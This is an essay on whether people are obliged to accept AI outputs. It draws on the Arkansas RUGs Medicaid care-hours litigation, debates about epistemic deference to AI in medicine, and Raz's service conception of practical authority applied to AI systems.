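# Must People Accept Decisions Made by AI Systems? Obligation, Contestation and Responsibility

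## What accepting an AI decision means, and for whom

Governments, employers, banks, hospitals and courts use AI systems to recommend decisions about people, and sometimes to make them. These systems take in information about a case and output a score, a recommendation, an answer or a decision that takes effect automatically. Many people also ask chatbots what they should do in their own lives. Whether anyone is obliged to accept these outputs is partly an old question. Political philosophers have long asked when citizens must obey a state, and philosophers of knowledge have asked when a layperson should simply believe an expert. Lawyers ask who may challenge an automated decision and who is liable for a bad one.

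"Accept" is a loose word, and much of the disagreement depends on what it means and who is doing the accepting. A case from Arkansas is old by the standards of the technology, but it includes the main positions and has an unusually full court record.

### Tammy Dobbs and the Arkansas care algorithm

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and lived at home in Arkansas with the help of a carer, whom the state paid through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For years she received 56 hours of care a week, the most the programme allowed. In 2016 an assessor came to her house, asked her a long list of questions, typed in the answers and told her that she would now get 32 hours. Her condition had not improved. *The Algorithm Made Me Do It* (Silk, 2024) reports that when Dobbs pressed for an explanation, the official could only say, "Sorry, that's what the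 computer is ..." Silk gives no source for the quote, but it fits what later emerged about the assessor's job.

Until the end of 2015, a nurse decided how many hours of care each person received. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout that the non-profit law firm wrote for people in the programme, reports that the nurse then went on asking more than 280 questions but could no longer set the hours. Instead, a procedure called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, had picked those numbers itself and admitted in court papers that it had lost the data behind them. When it reviewed the results in May 2016, it found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours.

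RUGs was a fixed scoring rule written in advance, unlike today's chatbots, which learn their rules from examples. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm as an if-then operation that works like a flowchart, and RUGs fits that description well. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who fought the system, nevertheless acknowledges in Connecticut Public's *TechTonic Justice's Kevin De Liban discusses how AI can cause problems* (2025) that advanced statistical analysis lay behind it. According to *Signs of Inequality?*, a study of home care in Europe, the 23 groups explained between 37.3% and 43.5% of the variation in how much care people used in various countries. That may be respectable for planning a budget, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so the groups could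 be a poor guide to how much care one person, such as Dobbs, would use.

The rule was simple, but senior officials testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. De Liban recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that this went on for more than a year and a half. Evidently a system can be opaque without machine learning, in the sense that the people who use it or live under it cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Outsiders get details wrong too. Silk writes that the algorithm did not consider cerebral palsy, but Legal Aid's handout lists it among the diagnoses that counted. The problem was a coding error that gave hundreds of people the wrong hours.

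Two lawsuits followed. The first went to trial in federal court in October 2016 on behalf of Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, whose care had dropped from 46 hours a week to 35. Brant Fries, who invented the algorithms, testified, and it emerged that the state's software had put her in too mild a category (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016). In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Marshall (2016) ruled for Jacobs on her claim that the state had given her inadequate notice, but against her on the claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. The state had to restore her hours unless it gave specific written reasons for the cut.

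Seven other recipients sued in state court in January 2017. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' own chronology, the court barred it on May 14, 2018 from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it had properly adopted the rule, because its public notice had not disclosed how significant the change was. The department then issued a new rule that took effect in October 2018, and the court lifted the ban. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Womack (2019), writing for the state's supreme court, dismissed the department's appeal as moot. The recipients won on notice and procedure, but neither ruling held that a state may not set care hours by formula. Dobbs was not a named plaintiff, though the 2018 order covered her. Her hours had gone back up after the federal ruling, down when the state rewrote its notices, and up again while she appealed.

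### Who is accepting, and what

Dobbs was the decision subject, the person a decision is about. The assessor who visited her was a user, someone who consults a system or acts on its output. The department was the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to work and sets the rules for its use. How much a user can do depends on the deployer. Nurses asked much the same questions in 2015 and 2016, but in 2015 Dobbs could have argued with the nurse about the number of hours, and the nurse could have changed it.

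Deployers also take instructions. During the state lawsuit, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal Medicaid official wrote that Arkansas "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate the hours, because the federal government had approved a programme that included an assessment tool. The department also depended on the researchers who designed the groups and the company that supplied the software. Crawford and Schultz (2019) observe in *AI Systems as State Actors* that many state governments disclaim knowledge when someone challenges such tools, and that legal scholars have given very little attention to holding the vendors accountable.

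Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job is in a different position from any of these people. She is both the user and the person the output is about. The company that runs the chatbot is a deployer, but it has no power over her job, and she can ignore the answer. The difference is less clear when the deployer also makes the decision. Axios reports that some states are introducing AI-assisted chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. Suppose one of them wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify, and she never applies. She goes without care but has nothing to appeal, because the state has made no decision about her and sent her no notice.

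It also matters what kind of output people have in front of them. A recommendation leaves the user free to set it aside. A directive tells someone what to do and purports to settle the matter. Had the software suggested 32 hours and left the nurse free to write down 56, she would have had a recommendation. As things stood she had a directive, although its force came from the department's rules and not from the software. (Whether a machine could itself have practical authority, the power to give someone a duty to act by telling them to, is a harder question.)

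Some decisions take effect without a person acting on them first, and they don't need anyone's acceptance to work. In 2019 Arkansas replaced RUGs with another algorithmic tool, and three recipients sued over it. They alleged that the department had programmed its computers to end or reduce benefits within ten days of a notice, whether or not the recipient had appealed. *Elder v. Gillespie* (Smith, 2022), a federal appeals ruling, let the suit go forward on those allegations without deciding whether they were true. The department conceded that it had cut off the three recipients while their appeals were pending, and called it a mistake. When a decision takes effect this way, the care stops whatever the recipient believes about it, and she can only put up with the result or fight it.

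### Four things "accept" can mean

Accepting an AI system's output can mean believing that it is right or using it as a guide to what to do. A person can also comply with a decision she thinks is mistaken, by doing or putting up with what it requires. And sometimes people say that someone has accepted a decision when they mean that she has given up her claim to complain. These meanings are easy to confuse, but in Arkansas people accepted decisions in some of these senses and not in others.

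A person can believe a system's output is right without acting on it or accepting how it was reached. The department kept defending RUGs in court, and its officials presumably thought the results sound, but from February 2017 a restraining order stopped them from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours. A recipient might have thought 32 hours a fair estimate of her needs and still have objected that nobody would tell her how the state had reached it. Jacobs won on much the same objection, which did not depend on her hours being wrong.

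The nurses, by contrast, acted on the output. According to Legal Aid, they did not know how the algorithm worked, so they were poorly placed to believe or doubt it. Deference usually means adopting a belief or a course of action because a system gave it, without judging the matter oneself. The department required its nurses to defer in action, but they could keep their own opinion of what Dobbs needed.

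Dobbs, meanwhile, disagreed with the cut but complied, though that is perhaps too active a word, since she could hardly use hours that the state would not pay for. She planned for the cut by weighing trips to church against a clean house, and she appealed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes obeying, which is doing what someone says because they say it, from conforming, which is doing what they say for whatever reason. Dobbs conformed, and a state can rightly be satisfied with that. Recipients could even lawfully delay conforming by appealing within ten days, which let them keep their old hours until the hearing, at the risk of owing the state for the extra care if they lost.

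Accepting a decision can also mean giving up the claim to complain about it. When Arkansas officials discussed the cerebral palsy error among themselves, some suggested that people who had not appealed had waived their right to fight the cut, though another official argued for compensating them. That suggestion treats silence as consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports A. John Simmons's conditions for tacit consent to a government: everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, it must be clear how and when one gives it, and the consequences of dissent must not be too severe. By that standard, the officials had a weak case. A recipient who let the deadline pass had no way of knowing about an error that the department itself had missed, and she may well have thought the cut wrong all along. Conversely, someone who had promised in advance never to appeal would have given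 up her claim to complain before there was any output to believe, act on or comply with.

### Standing and responsibility

The recipients wanted their hours back, but that was not all they wanted. Louella Jones, one of the seven plaintiffs in the state case, said in a statement from Legal Aid of Arkansas (2017), "I want the chance to explain" what the algorithm had done to her. Restoring her hours without a word would not have given her that. Her complaint concerned her moral standing, which is a person's position among others as someone to whom they owe reasons, who can make claims on them, and who must answer for what she does. (Lawyers use "standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a suit.)

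Other people owe reasons to a person with moral standing, so they may not simply announce a result that changes her life. Marshall's order made this a legal duty by requiring notices that explained in plain terms why the benefits were going down. A person with moral standing is also answerable to others, who can rightly ask her to explain and justify what she does. The assessor in Silk's account declined to answer for the number, reasonably, since she had not set it. But she had also lost something, because nurses had set these hours by professional judgment for years and now a nurse only passed on the result. If everyone above the assessor gives the same reply, Dobbs has nobody to whom she can address her claim.

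The word "responsible" has several senses, and the eleven hours a week that Ethel Jacobs lost can illustrate each. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. The nurse who recorded Jacobs's answers, the company whose software misplaced her and the officials who brought in RUGs all had it. Answerability means that others can rightly ask someone to explain and justify an act, whether or not blame follows. The officials were answerable for the cut even though they could not explain the procedure behind it. Blameworthiness means deserving blame, which normally requires enough control and knowledge. The nurse had little of either, but the officials could at least have found out how RUGs worked before they used it. Legal liability means being subject to a remedy that a court can impose. It fell on Cindy Gillespie, the department's director, in her official capacity, which did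 not settle whether she personally deserved blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

Liability can also depend on rules that have little to do with fault. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyer, explains that people who sue a state over Medicaid can usually win a change in its practices but not damages, because the state has immunity. Jacobs, for example, won an order and her lawyer's fees. In the later case over the replacement tool, the plaintiffs also sued officials as individuals. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023), the department settled after the appeals court let that suit proceed, and each plaintiff received $120,000 of the $460,000.

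This raises two questions. The first is whether Dobbs, her nurse, or a person reading a chatbot's answer has any obligation to believe the output, act on it, comply with it, or stop complaining about it. The second is how acceptance affects people's standing. If Dobbs has to live with a number that nobody can explain to her, others may no longer be treating her as someone to whom they owe reasons. A nurse who passes the number on may also be unable to answer for what she does.

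## When to believe a system that is more accurate than you

The Arkansas nurses had to act on the RUGs number whatever they thought of it, and they had little reason to believe it. But suppose that, over thousands of cases, the software's estimates had been right more often than the nurses' own. A nurse who thought Dobbs needed 56 hours would then have had to ask whether her opinion should still count for anything once she had seen the software's estimate.

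### Epistemic authority without beliefs

An epistemic authority for a person is a source so much better placed than she is on a subject that she has special reason to believe what she learns from it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses a fuller definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. The source must be in a substantially better position than she is, she must correctly believe that it is, and it must be able and prepared to help her reach her goal, such as a correct diagnosis. Authority on this definition is relative to a person, so a family doctor may be an authority on a rash for her patient but not for a dermatologist.

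Much of the vocabulary in this field, including "prepared to help", suggests a person. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone who passes on superior knowledge by testimony, and that most of them think testimony requires an intention to communicate. If current AI systems have no intentions, which Bell presumes, they can't literally be epistemic authorities. Rico Hauswald proposes revising the concept so that AI systems can qualify, partly because people already defer to some things that have no beliefs. Bell would keep the concept as it is and treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier to work out how far to rely on it.

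Lange agrees with Hauswald, and argues that because AI systems plainly serve as epistemic authorities already, any definition that requires an authority to have beliefs must be wrong. This argument is rather hasty, because the intuition behind it may only be that some of these systems are reliable, and a philosopher who reserves the word "authority" for people can agree with that.

If authority is a power, an AI system may be unable to have it. Linda Zagzebski, whose book *Epistemic Authority* set off much of this debate, holds that an authority has a normative power, which is the ability to change what reasons other people have. She thinks someone can have this power merely by holding a belief, as when a person looking for a lecture room follows a crowd that seems to know the way. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, objects that the crowd has not told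 anyone anything. People exercise normative powers through acts such as ordering, which they generally perform in order to change someone's reasons, and walking to a lecture is not such an act. By this test, a diagnostic system without intentions probably has no normative power over a doctor's beliefs. But McMyler allows that it can be reasonable to let another person's belief replace one's own reasons even when that person has no authority, so the nurse's problem remains even if the software is not an authority.

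### The track-record argument

Preemptionism is the view that an epistemic authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons on a question instead of being weighed with them. Zagzebski modelled it on Joseph Raz's theory of practical authority, and Raz himself applied the idea to expert advice. In a passage that McMyler quotes, he wrote that someone who takes such advice but doesn't let it preempt her own assessment of the evidence does not benefit from it.

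The main argument for the view appeals to track records. Spelled out for a doctor and a diagnostic system, it runs as follows:

1. On diagnoses of this kind, the system is right more often than the doctor.
2. If she weighs her own reasons against its output, she will sometimes reject the output.
3. When she rejects it, she will be wrong more often than right.
4. So weighing will give her fewer correct diagnoses than adopting the output every time.
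5. She ought to form her beliefs in the way that makes the most of them correct.
6. Therefore she ought to let the output replace her own reasons.

Testing can show whether the system is right more often than the doctor. The argument's weak point is the claim that she will usually be wrong when she rejects the output. This doesn't follow from the system's better average, because she may reject the output only in unusual cases where she knows more. The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which support only adopting the system's answer. A doctor could do that while keeping her own reasons in view.

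Suppose the question is whether a patient has a certain disease. The system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that the cases the system gets wrong are no harder for the doctor than any others. Out of 1,000 patients, both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the other 260, or 26%, and the system is right in 180 of those, or 69%.

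A doctor who always follows the system gets 900 patients right. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, she loses 90 correct answers and gains 40, which leaves her with 850. Overriding helps only if she can pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time. Suppose she overrides the system for just 50 patients, who share a feature she knows it handles badly, and she is right about 30 of them. Then she gets 910 right. Her general accuracy of 80% does not show how often she is right when she and the system disagree, which is only 31% of the time.

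In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for her, the argument for following it gets stronger. Suppose both are wrong about 80 patients instead of 20, while each one's overall accuracy stays the same. They now disagree about only 140 patients, and the system is right about 120 of those, or 86%.

The doctor's own opinion is still useful, even if she never overrides the system. If her errors and the system's are independent, they are right for 720 of the 740 patients they agree on (97%), but when they disagree the system is right only 69% of the time. A doctor who disregarded her own reasons would be 90% confident in both situations. She would give the same answers as a colleague who weighed the evidence correctly, but she wouldn't know which patients needed another test.

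### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange calls the version for machines "AI Preemptionism", the view that a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial epistemic authority as replacing her own reasons for or against a belief. He sees the appeal, since a system that does one narrow task doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. But he thinks three familiar objections to preemptionism become more serious when the authority is an AI system.

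One objection to preemptionism, the view that an authority's opinion should replace your own reasons, is that no authority has every relevant fact. A patient may know something that her doctor does not, and that knowledge is lost if she lets the doctor's opinion replace her reasons. Lange worries that users who see an AI system's impressive record but cannot see how it works will assume that whatever they know has already been taken into account. This worry is partly psychological, and a preemptionist can reply that everyone admits a system with 90% accuracy is wrong one time in ten. The worry has more force when the user has information that never went into the system, such as how a patient looked when she stood up.

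Another objection, which Lange takes from Jennifer Lackey, is that people who have learned to trust the wrong authorities cannot discover the mistake if they have let those authorities replace their own reasons. Lange argues that AI systems can make this worse because they shape what people see and show none of the hesitation or inconsistency that reveals a bad human expert. That description fits an image classifier better than a current chatbot, which will give reasons and express doubts at length. But fluent reasons can also mislead, because they may not reflect how the system arrived at its answer.

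The last objection is that preemption can leave people not knowing the grounds for their beliefs. A doctor who accepts a colleague's diagnosis can usually reconstruct some of the reasoning behind it, because they had similar training. If she accepts an opaque system's diagnosis and stops considering her own reasons, she doesn't know which features of the scan mattered. This challenges the assumption that correct beliefs are all she should want. A patient may well care only whether the diagnosis is right, but the doctor also has to understand it, because she must explain it to the patient and notice when the next case is different.

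Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the output is one reason among the user's others, though a weighty one. He turns this into a rule with four conditions. A user should withhold or revisit her deference if:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees; or
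- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

Otherwise she defers. The Arkansas case would have met at least one of these conditions, because the coding error involving cerebral palsy was the kind of recurring error that should end deference once someone knows about it.

In ordinary cases, however, this rule probably differs little from preemption. A preemptionist already applies her view only to recognised authorities, and a system is not an authority on questions outside its domain or those it is known to get wrong. When comparable authorities disagree, she has no single output to put in place of her own reasons. That leaves reasons the system did not take into account, and here Lange does give the user's own view a role. But Raz makes a similar allowance for practical authority. In the passage McMyler cites, an authority's directive replaces "some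 of" a person's other reasons, so others can survive.

The doctor with 80% accuracy is not comparably reliable to the system, so her disagreement with it does not by itself trigger any of the four conditions. Unless she knows something extra about a patient, she should defer in all 260 disagreements under Lange's rule, just as she would under preemptionism. The rule also covers only whether to believe a diagnosis or its opposite, so it does not account for the difference between 97% and 69% confidence. A total evidence view should handle that difference well, and Lange's broader definition, on which the system's output is added to the user's own reasons, could do so.

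Lange's view remains distinctive in requiring the user to keep paying attention. A doctor can't notice that she has relevant information unless she keeps examining patients and thinking about them. Lange argues that this would protect her skills and give a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. He also thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference, though well-validated medical imaging tools are among those that come close. It is an empirical question whether doctors who defer by default do keep paying attention, and whether they can tell when to stop deferring.

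### Doctors, machines and both together

Medicine has the best evidence on both points, including a large recent comparison. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has language models work through a case as a simulated panel of clinicians. Medical AI models typically take in all of a patient's information at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO first chooses what to ask about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes a simulation of this process in which a second language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the case file and releases information as the diagnostician,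 human or machine, asks for it.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%. On 325 more typical cases, drawn from the records of emergency patients admitted to a hospital, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The doctors could consult reference materials, which answers the complaint that doctors in the earlier paper had worked without books, colleagues or the internet.

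These figures make the system a plausible authority for a generalist working alone, but not for everyone. Hard cases like these usually go to specialists or medical teams. *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, notes that the study included neither. The study also involved no live patients, although Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston with patients who consent. For now, a doctor treating patients could fairly cite Lange's condition about validated domains. But she could face the same problem without Microsoft's software, because OpenAI's GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases. The orchestrator added only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost of tests.

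If errors were independent, a generalist would be right and MAI-DxO wrong in about 6% of the hard cases, and the reverse would be true in about 53%. Overriding the system would improve accuracy only if she corrected more cases from the 6% than she got wrong from the 53%.

Doctors do not seem to be good at judging when to believe a system that is more accurate than they are. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who checks its work will probably make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the essay's main evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans and AI improved results where the humans were better than the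 AI, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which credits the meta-analysis to Vaccaro and colleagues, adds that neither explanations from the AI nor information about its confidence accounted for why some combinations did better than others. This weakens the hope that a system's explanations will show its users when to overrule it.

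The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, and summaries of that review can leave quite different impressions. According to a quotation in Medical Economics, teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, and did not surpass the better of the two working alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the review to Liu and colleagues, reports that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. These findings are compatible. The doctor who overrides the system in a random half of disagreements improves from 80% to 85% with its help but still falls short of the system's 90%. A hospital that compared her only with her unaided self would be right to call the software a success, but that comparison would not show that she should be overruling it.

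The same ambiguity affects more favourable reviews. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams, but a benefit can mean only that the team did better than a doctor without AI. Most of the studies also measured short-term task performance, not patient outcomes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone in studies of language models that included an AI-only group, though it describes the evidence as preliminary.

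The results are poor partly because doctors give the AI's output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure, yet giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. This is in some tension with the exception that Emanuel and his co-authors make for radiology, which epocrates says they make because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and uncertain output did harm. Rajpurkar therefore proposed letting the AI read the cases in which its confidence is high and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its output only when they were unsure.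 This is a more definite instruction than telling a doctor to weigh everything, and it doesn't depend on her noticing when the AI is wrong.

There is also good evidence that doctors' opinions contain information that AI systems lack. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined diagnoses from several people and several AI models. The groups of models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but when the models failed, humans often knew the answer. Mixed groups did best because humans and machines made different kinds of mistakes. This gives some support to a total evidence view, but because the study pooled the judgments of a group, it doesn't show that a single doctor can tell when to trust herself over the system.

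Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people would not, but their preference isn't evidence about whether physicians or language models are right more often.

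Deferring to a system may also erode a person's skill. Medical Economics mentions signs that doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance lose some skill. If the accuracy of the doctor in the invented example fell from 80% to 70%, the system would be right in 79% of their disagreements instead of 69%. The longer she deferred, the more reasonable deferring would become, and the less able she would be to spot the exceptions. Lange hopes that his rule would prevent this, but a rule of deferring by default may not give her enough practice. Diagnosing some patients herself before seeing the system's output would probably help.

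On balance, the track-record argument succeeds within limits. A doctor ought to believe a system's output when good tests show that it is clearly more accurate than she is on cases like the one in front of her, and she has no specific reason to think this case is an exception. She should be less confident in the output if she would have reached a different conclusion herself. Little of this applies to the woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, because there is no comparable record of correct answers to that question.

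### Believing the output and doing what it recommends

Even where a person ought to believe an output, this "ought" concerns good reasoning. A patient who dismisses a well-tested diagnosis makes a mistake, but she does not ordinarily wrong anyone by making it. (Her doctor might, because doctors owe their patients competent care.)

A doctor who believes a diagnosis must also decide what to do about it. Suppose the system finds no disease, the doctor suspects there is one, and the system's answer has a 69% chance of being right. The doctor should think the patient is probably healthy. But if the disease is deadly and another test is cheap and safe, she should order the test, because a 31% chance of missing the disease is far too high. How bad each mistake would be matters as much as how likely it is, and a system that is excellent at diagnosis may not be especially good at judging how bad a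 mistake would be. The patient, too, can accept that an operation would probably lengthen her life and still refuse it.

An obligation to obey requires more than accuracy. McMyler gives the example of a man who copies his neighbour's gardening because she is better at it. This is sensible, but he isn't obeying her, because she hasn't told him to do anything. Raz connects the right to direct people with how well they would do by following the directions, but his test is for whether directives bind, so it applies only to someone who is already issuing them. A diagnostic system that estimates a 90% chance of cancer gives the patient a strong reason to believe that she is ill, but it has not ordered her to have treatment.

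## Whether an AI system can have authority over a person

Many kinds of software issue instructions. A satnav plays a recorded "turn left", warehouse software assigns a worker her next shelf, and a chatbot will reply in the imperative when asked what to do. The wording alone doesn't create a duty to obey, since a passer-by can also say "turn left". What would have to be true of a system for its instructions to bind the people who receive them?

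Most answers start from the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how "subjecting one's will to that of another" can be justified. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought nobody could justify it, because everyone has a duty to judge for herself whether an act is right. Raz replied that a person who insists on judging for herself sometimes acts worse than if she had followed someone else's directive.

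### Raz's service conception

Raz called his theory the service conception, because it treats authorities as existing to help the people they direct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, between them give its parts as follows:

- The dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances.
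- The normal justification thesis: the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably comply better with the reasons she already has if she accepts A's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to act on those reasons directly.
- The independence condition: the matter must be one on which it is better for B to conform to reason than to decide for herself without A's help.
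- The preemption thesis: a binding directive excludes and takes the place of some of B's own reasons, instead of joining them on the scales.

Raz tests whether an authority is legitimate by the normal justification thesis and the independence condition, though he concedes that passing both is not always enough. The independence condition excludes matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. In the encyclopedia's example, government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose alone, but he should still choose his own friends.

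Preemption depends on what Raz calls exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. Before the ban, a member might have had reasons to bring a slide: the water is calm, her children are bored and one small slide would bother nobody. The ban gives her a reason not to bring one, and also a reason not to act on considerations like these, however many she can list. Raz writes that exclusionary reasons win "not by weight but by kind". Their scope is limited, though. If a swimmer is drowning and a slide is the only thing that floats, the ban does not exclude the rescue as a reason to use it.

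The member may still think the ban is silly, as long as she does not act on that belief. (The preemption Lange rejects is about what to believe.) The ban also binds her because the board issued it, not because of its merits, so if the board had voted to allow slides, that rule would have bound her too. Philosophers call such reasons content-independent.

On Raz's theory, a directive binds only people who would do better by following it, and only on matters where they would, so nobody has authority over everyone about everything. For this reason Raz doubts that states have all the authority they claim. A directive can bind even when it is somewhat mistaken, because a person who reopened the question every time would lose the benefit of having an authority. Raz makes an exception for clear mistakes, which a person can notice without going through all the reasons again.

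### The argument for AI authority

Nothing in this theory seems, at first, to require an authority to be human. Suppose volunteers run an app that works out wildfire escape routes from road sensors and the locations of thousands of phones. No government has adopted it. In past fires, residents who followed it got out sooner and blocked fewer fire engines than those who chose their own way. When a new fire starts, the app shows one resident an instruction to leave immediately by the northern road, though the southern road looks quicker to her.

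1. If a person would conform better to her reasons by accepting a source's directives as binding, and the matter is not one she should decide for herself, the source has authority over her on that matter.
2. The app issues directives that rest on reasons she already has, which are to get her family out alive and to keep the roads clear for others.
3. She will conform better to those reasons by accepting the directives as binding than by working out a route herself.
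4. It is not important that she choose her own escape route.
5. So the app has authority over her during the fire.
6. An authority's directives replace her own reasons on the matter.
7. So she has a duty to take the northern road, and the fact that the southern one looks quicker no longer counts.

The case for AI authority is stronger here than it would be for most real systems, because the stakes are high, the system's record is good and people need to coordinate. Raz considers the need to coordinate a major source of political authority.

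The claim that the app issues directives is open to question. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, draw two practical requirements from Raz. An authority must be able to communicate its directives to the people concerned, and they must be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing the reasons behind it. The app meets both more clearly than many statutes do. But Rabanos and Spaić add that an authority must be capable of issuing directives in the first place, and Raz writes that people who exercise authority impose duties "simply by expressing an intention to do so". David Enoch, whose account the encyclopedia describes, explicitly requires an authority to intend to give someone a reason, communicate that intention, and intend the reason to depend on her recognising that intention. If the app has no intentions, it can't do this.

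Rabanos and Spaić think that law, at least, does not require an author's intention. They open with an ordinance in Porto Alegre, Brazil. A councilman had ChatGPT write it from a 49-word prompt, and the 35-member council adopted it without knowing where the text came from. The example shows that nobody need have intended the particular words, but not that a text can bind people without any human decision, because the draft bound nobody until the council adopted it. The volunteers who built the app may similarly provide the intention that the app lacks, since they meant residents to act on its instructions. But then the volunteers, rather than the app, seem to be issuing the directives.

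Besides being accurate, the app has to serve the resident's own reasons, which include her duties as well as her interests. She has a duty not to trap her neighbours, so a route that takes her ten minutes longer but keeps the fire engines moving may serve her reasons well. A navigation company that steered drivers past paying advertisers would violate the dependence thesis even if its routes were fairly quick. A good record with residents in general also does not establish that this resident would do better by following the app, since a retired firefighter who knows every track in the valley might do worse.

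The independence condition causes no trouble in a fire, because nobody needs to choose their own escape route for the sake of autonomy. It is harder to apply if a system can judge better than a daughter when her father should move into a care home. Placani argues that people may have no way to compare the value of conforming better to reason with the value of deciding for themselves, and this looks like such a case. The difficulty will grow as systems improve. The normal justification thesis limits the authority of human officials because no official is better than most people at most things. If a system gave better directions than people could find for themselves on nearly every subject, the independence condition would be almost the only limit on its authority. Star and Delmas (2011) remark in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that Raz's own statement of that condition is a little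 unclear.

### Satnavs and alarm clocks

If the argument works for the wildfire app, it seems to work for an ordinary satnav, which also finds routes better than most drivers do. Yet hardly anyone thinks drivers have a duty to obey a satnav. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall raises the same objection with the example of a talking alarm clock that says "You must get out of bed now!" The sleeper may be wise to treat this as an order, but Darwall denies that the clock has any authority over him.

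Star and Delmas are willing to accept that an AI system might have authority over a person. They begin with a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline. They think the coach's order to get up at seven would bind him. If a coach can have authority by reliably helping someone act on his own reasons, they see no reason why a reliable clock could not. They define practical authority thinly, as whatever a person really ought to follow in acting, whether or not anyone could blame him for not following it. A satnav can have authority in that sense too, but it is hard to see what calling it an authority adds to saying that it gives good directions.

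Raz has a more promising reply. Darwall also describes a financial adviser who has no authority to demand that her client invest, even though the client would do better by following her instructions. According to the encyclopedia, Raz could answer that the adviser is only recommending that the client buy the shares if she wants more money, and nobody has to want more money. For Raz, a duty applies to people whatever they want. A driver on her way to the beach has no duty to get there sooner, so she has no duty to turn left. But the resident in the fire has duties to her family and neighbours before the app displays anything.

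This separates the two cases, but it leaves AI systems with little authority over the things people most often ask them about, because many questions about money, careers and fitness concern goals that a person is free to drop.

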